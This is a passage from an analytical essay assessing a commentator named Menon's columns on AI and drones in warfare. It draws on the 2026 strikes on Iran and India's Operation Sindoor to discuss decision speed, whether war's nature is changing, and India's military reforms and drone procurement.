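None of these columns discusses whether AI speeds decisions beyond human judgement. The Pioneer's *India’s lesson from the West’s AI battlefield* raises this concern. Analysts once spent hours on satellite images and reviewed a few possible threats a day, while software can search the same images in seconds and evaluate hundreds. Leaders have sometimes avoided a catastrophe because they paused, and faster systems leave them less time to pause.

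The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some idea of the speed. American forces struck more than a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or even days, and that people still made the final decision on what to shoot. Both statements can be true, because planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand and many people worked at once, but they don't show how long anyone looked at a particular target.

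On the first day a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed well over a hundred people by Iranian counts. According to press reports, a preliminary American inquiry found that planners had used outdated data, from a time when the building was part of a neighbouring naval base. The reports do not establish that AI chose the target, and such mistakes happened before AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after its planners relied on bad maps. But AI lets a force strike more targets, which leads to more mistakes unless people have time to check. If one entry in a hundred is out of date, a force that strikes ten targets a day makes about one mistake every ten days, and one that strikes a thousand makes about ten a day.

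The two wars suggest that fast weapons do not force a government to start a war quickly, but that its leaders have much less freedom once the shooting has begun. India's cabinet took two weeks to decide on strikes that lasted minutes. By 10 May 2025, India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, were responding to each other's attacks within hours.

Menon also does not say in these columns whether surveillance now makes it impossible for forces to hide. His writing on small drones suggests that hiding is still possible, since they are so hard to detect. The evidence from Sindoor is mixed. Lt Gen Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian Army, said in July 2025 that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments, and that Pakistani officers had mentioned one of them during talks with India. If he was right, China was watching Indian forces without taking part in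 the fighting. Yet Indian missiles still reached Pakistan's air bases, so even with this information Pakistan apparently could not stop all of India's attacks.

### Nature or character

Menon wrote in early 2023 that war's nature does not change. He was writing about technology in general, and he does not apply the point to AI in the drone columns. Upadhyay disagrees, arguing that countries can now impose their will on an opponent without contact or physical force, so inflicted violence no longer defines war.

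The Forge takes the opposite side on AI in particular, arguing that no algorithm can predict how a war will go, though some enthusiasts expect machines to replace generals. In *The Coming Changes In Warfare*, Athale (2024), a retired Indian colonel, also sees no change in war's nature. He lists what is changing as the mix of people and machines, the dominance of sensors and the automation of some tactics, and he treats all of these as changes in war's character.

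Upadhyay's argument depends largely on what we call war. If one country shut down another's power grid by cyber attack and nobody fired a shot, Menon would have to say either that this is not war or that it is a kind of violence, because his definition of war requires violence. Both answers are defensible, and neither shows that shooting wars have changed their nature. The Forge's case rests on war being a human activity, so it becomes less convincing as machines make more of the decisions.

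So far, the fighting of 2025 and 2026 fits Menon's view. Politicians limited what Indian pilots could attack, and an outdated file seems to have made an American strike go wrong, which is an ordinary kind of friction. He is most likely to be proved wrong if, as in The Pioneer's concern about hesitation, leaders no longer have time to call off an escalation that none of them wanted.

Indian officials use the words loosely. Prokerala's *AI may shape future wars, but victory will depend on soldiers* reports that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in July 2026 that new technologies had "transformed the nature of warfare". Although this sounds like Upadhyay's view, "warfare" in Menon's terms covers only the methods of fighting, and Singh added that national resolve and trained soldiers would still win wars fought with AI.

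### What India has changed

India's largest planned military reform is theatre commands, in which one headquarters controls the army, navy and air force units in a region. At present most units belong to 17 single-service commands. This arrangement is especially awkward for dealing with drones, because an army gunner who cannot see the air force's radar picture may miss an enemy drone or shoot down a friendly one. Menon's drone columns do not mention theatre commands, though in 2021 he called for "a major reconfiguration" of how India deploys its forces against Pakistan.

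General Chauhan sent the defence minister a formal proposal for the commands in April 2026, according to a Tribune report in DRDO's press digest (2026). It still needed the government's approval. The government had given the chief of defence staff this task when it created the post at the end of 2019, so the proposal alone took more than six years. Sindoor went ahead without the new structure, and Sharma, in *From Operation Sindoor to AI Warfare*, credits the three services with growing synergy during the operation. But a long war on two fronts would be a much harder test of joint command than four days of strikes from a distance.

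India has moved faster on training. It has opened a drone warfare school and planned drone exercises for all three services, according to the German broadcaster DW. In March 2026 Lt Gen Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the army, said that commanders must know how an AI system processes battlefield data, which datasets it uses and whether an enemy could have manipulated it, according to RNA Media's *Commanders Must Be Technocrats* (2026). IANS's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026) describes a November seminar in Pune that covered AI-enabled weapons, defences against autonomous systems and pairing people with machines.

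This is sensible, and an officer with Shinghal's training might well ask how old a target file was. Menon has long had a different complaint, that Indian officers learn tactics and too little strategy. Knowing how an algorithm works would not have helped anyone foresee what followed Soleimani's death. Deccan Herald's *Rethinking the future of war* also warns that technology can overload the leaders who rely on it, and is useful only once an army has built it into its doctrine and tactics.

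India has done part of what Menon asked on purchasing. In July 2025, after Sindoor, the government announced Rs 1,950 crore in incentives for makers of civil and military drones, roughly the price of two MQ-9Bs. The Rs 1 lakh crore research fund that he discussed in 2024 opened only in November 2025, and it serves many industries besides defence. He had warned that everything would depend on how officials managed the money.

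Menon's worry about a single buyer was justified. According to Asia Times' *Why India's drone industry hasn't taken off* (2025), the armed forces often demanded advanced drones at prices too low for a start-up to grow on. Some firms gave prototypes away or sold them at a loss, hoping for later orders. They also paid a 28 per cent tax, while traders in Chennai and Delhi openly sold untaxed drone parts for less. The government cut the tax on drones to 5 per cent in September 2025.

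In *AI in Modern Warfare*, Joshi (2026) gives advice similar to Menon's, recommending that India close its gaps in AI selectively, favour weapons that let a weaker side hurt a stronger one, integrate the three services and keep people in command. Being selective is difficult when the same budget has to pay for imported aircraft, and Menon proposes a mix of large and small drones without giving a ratio.
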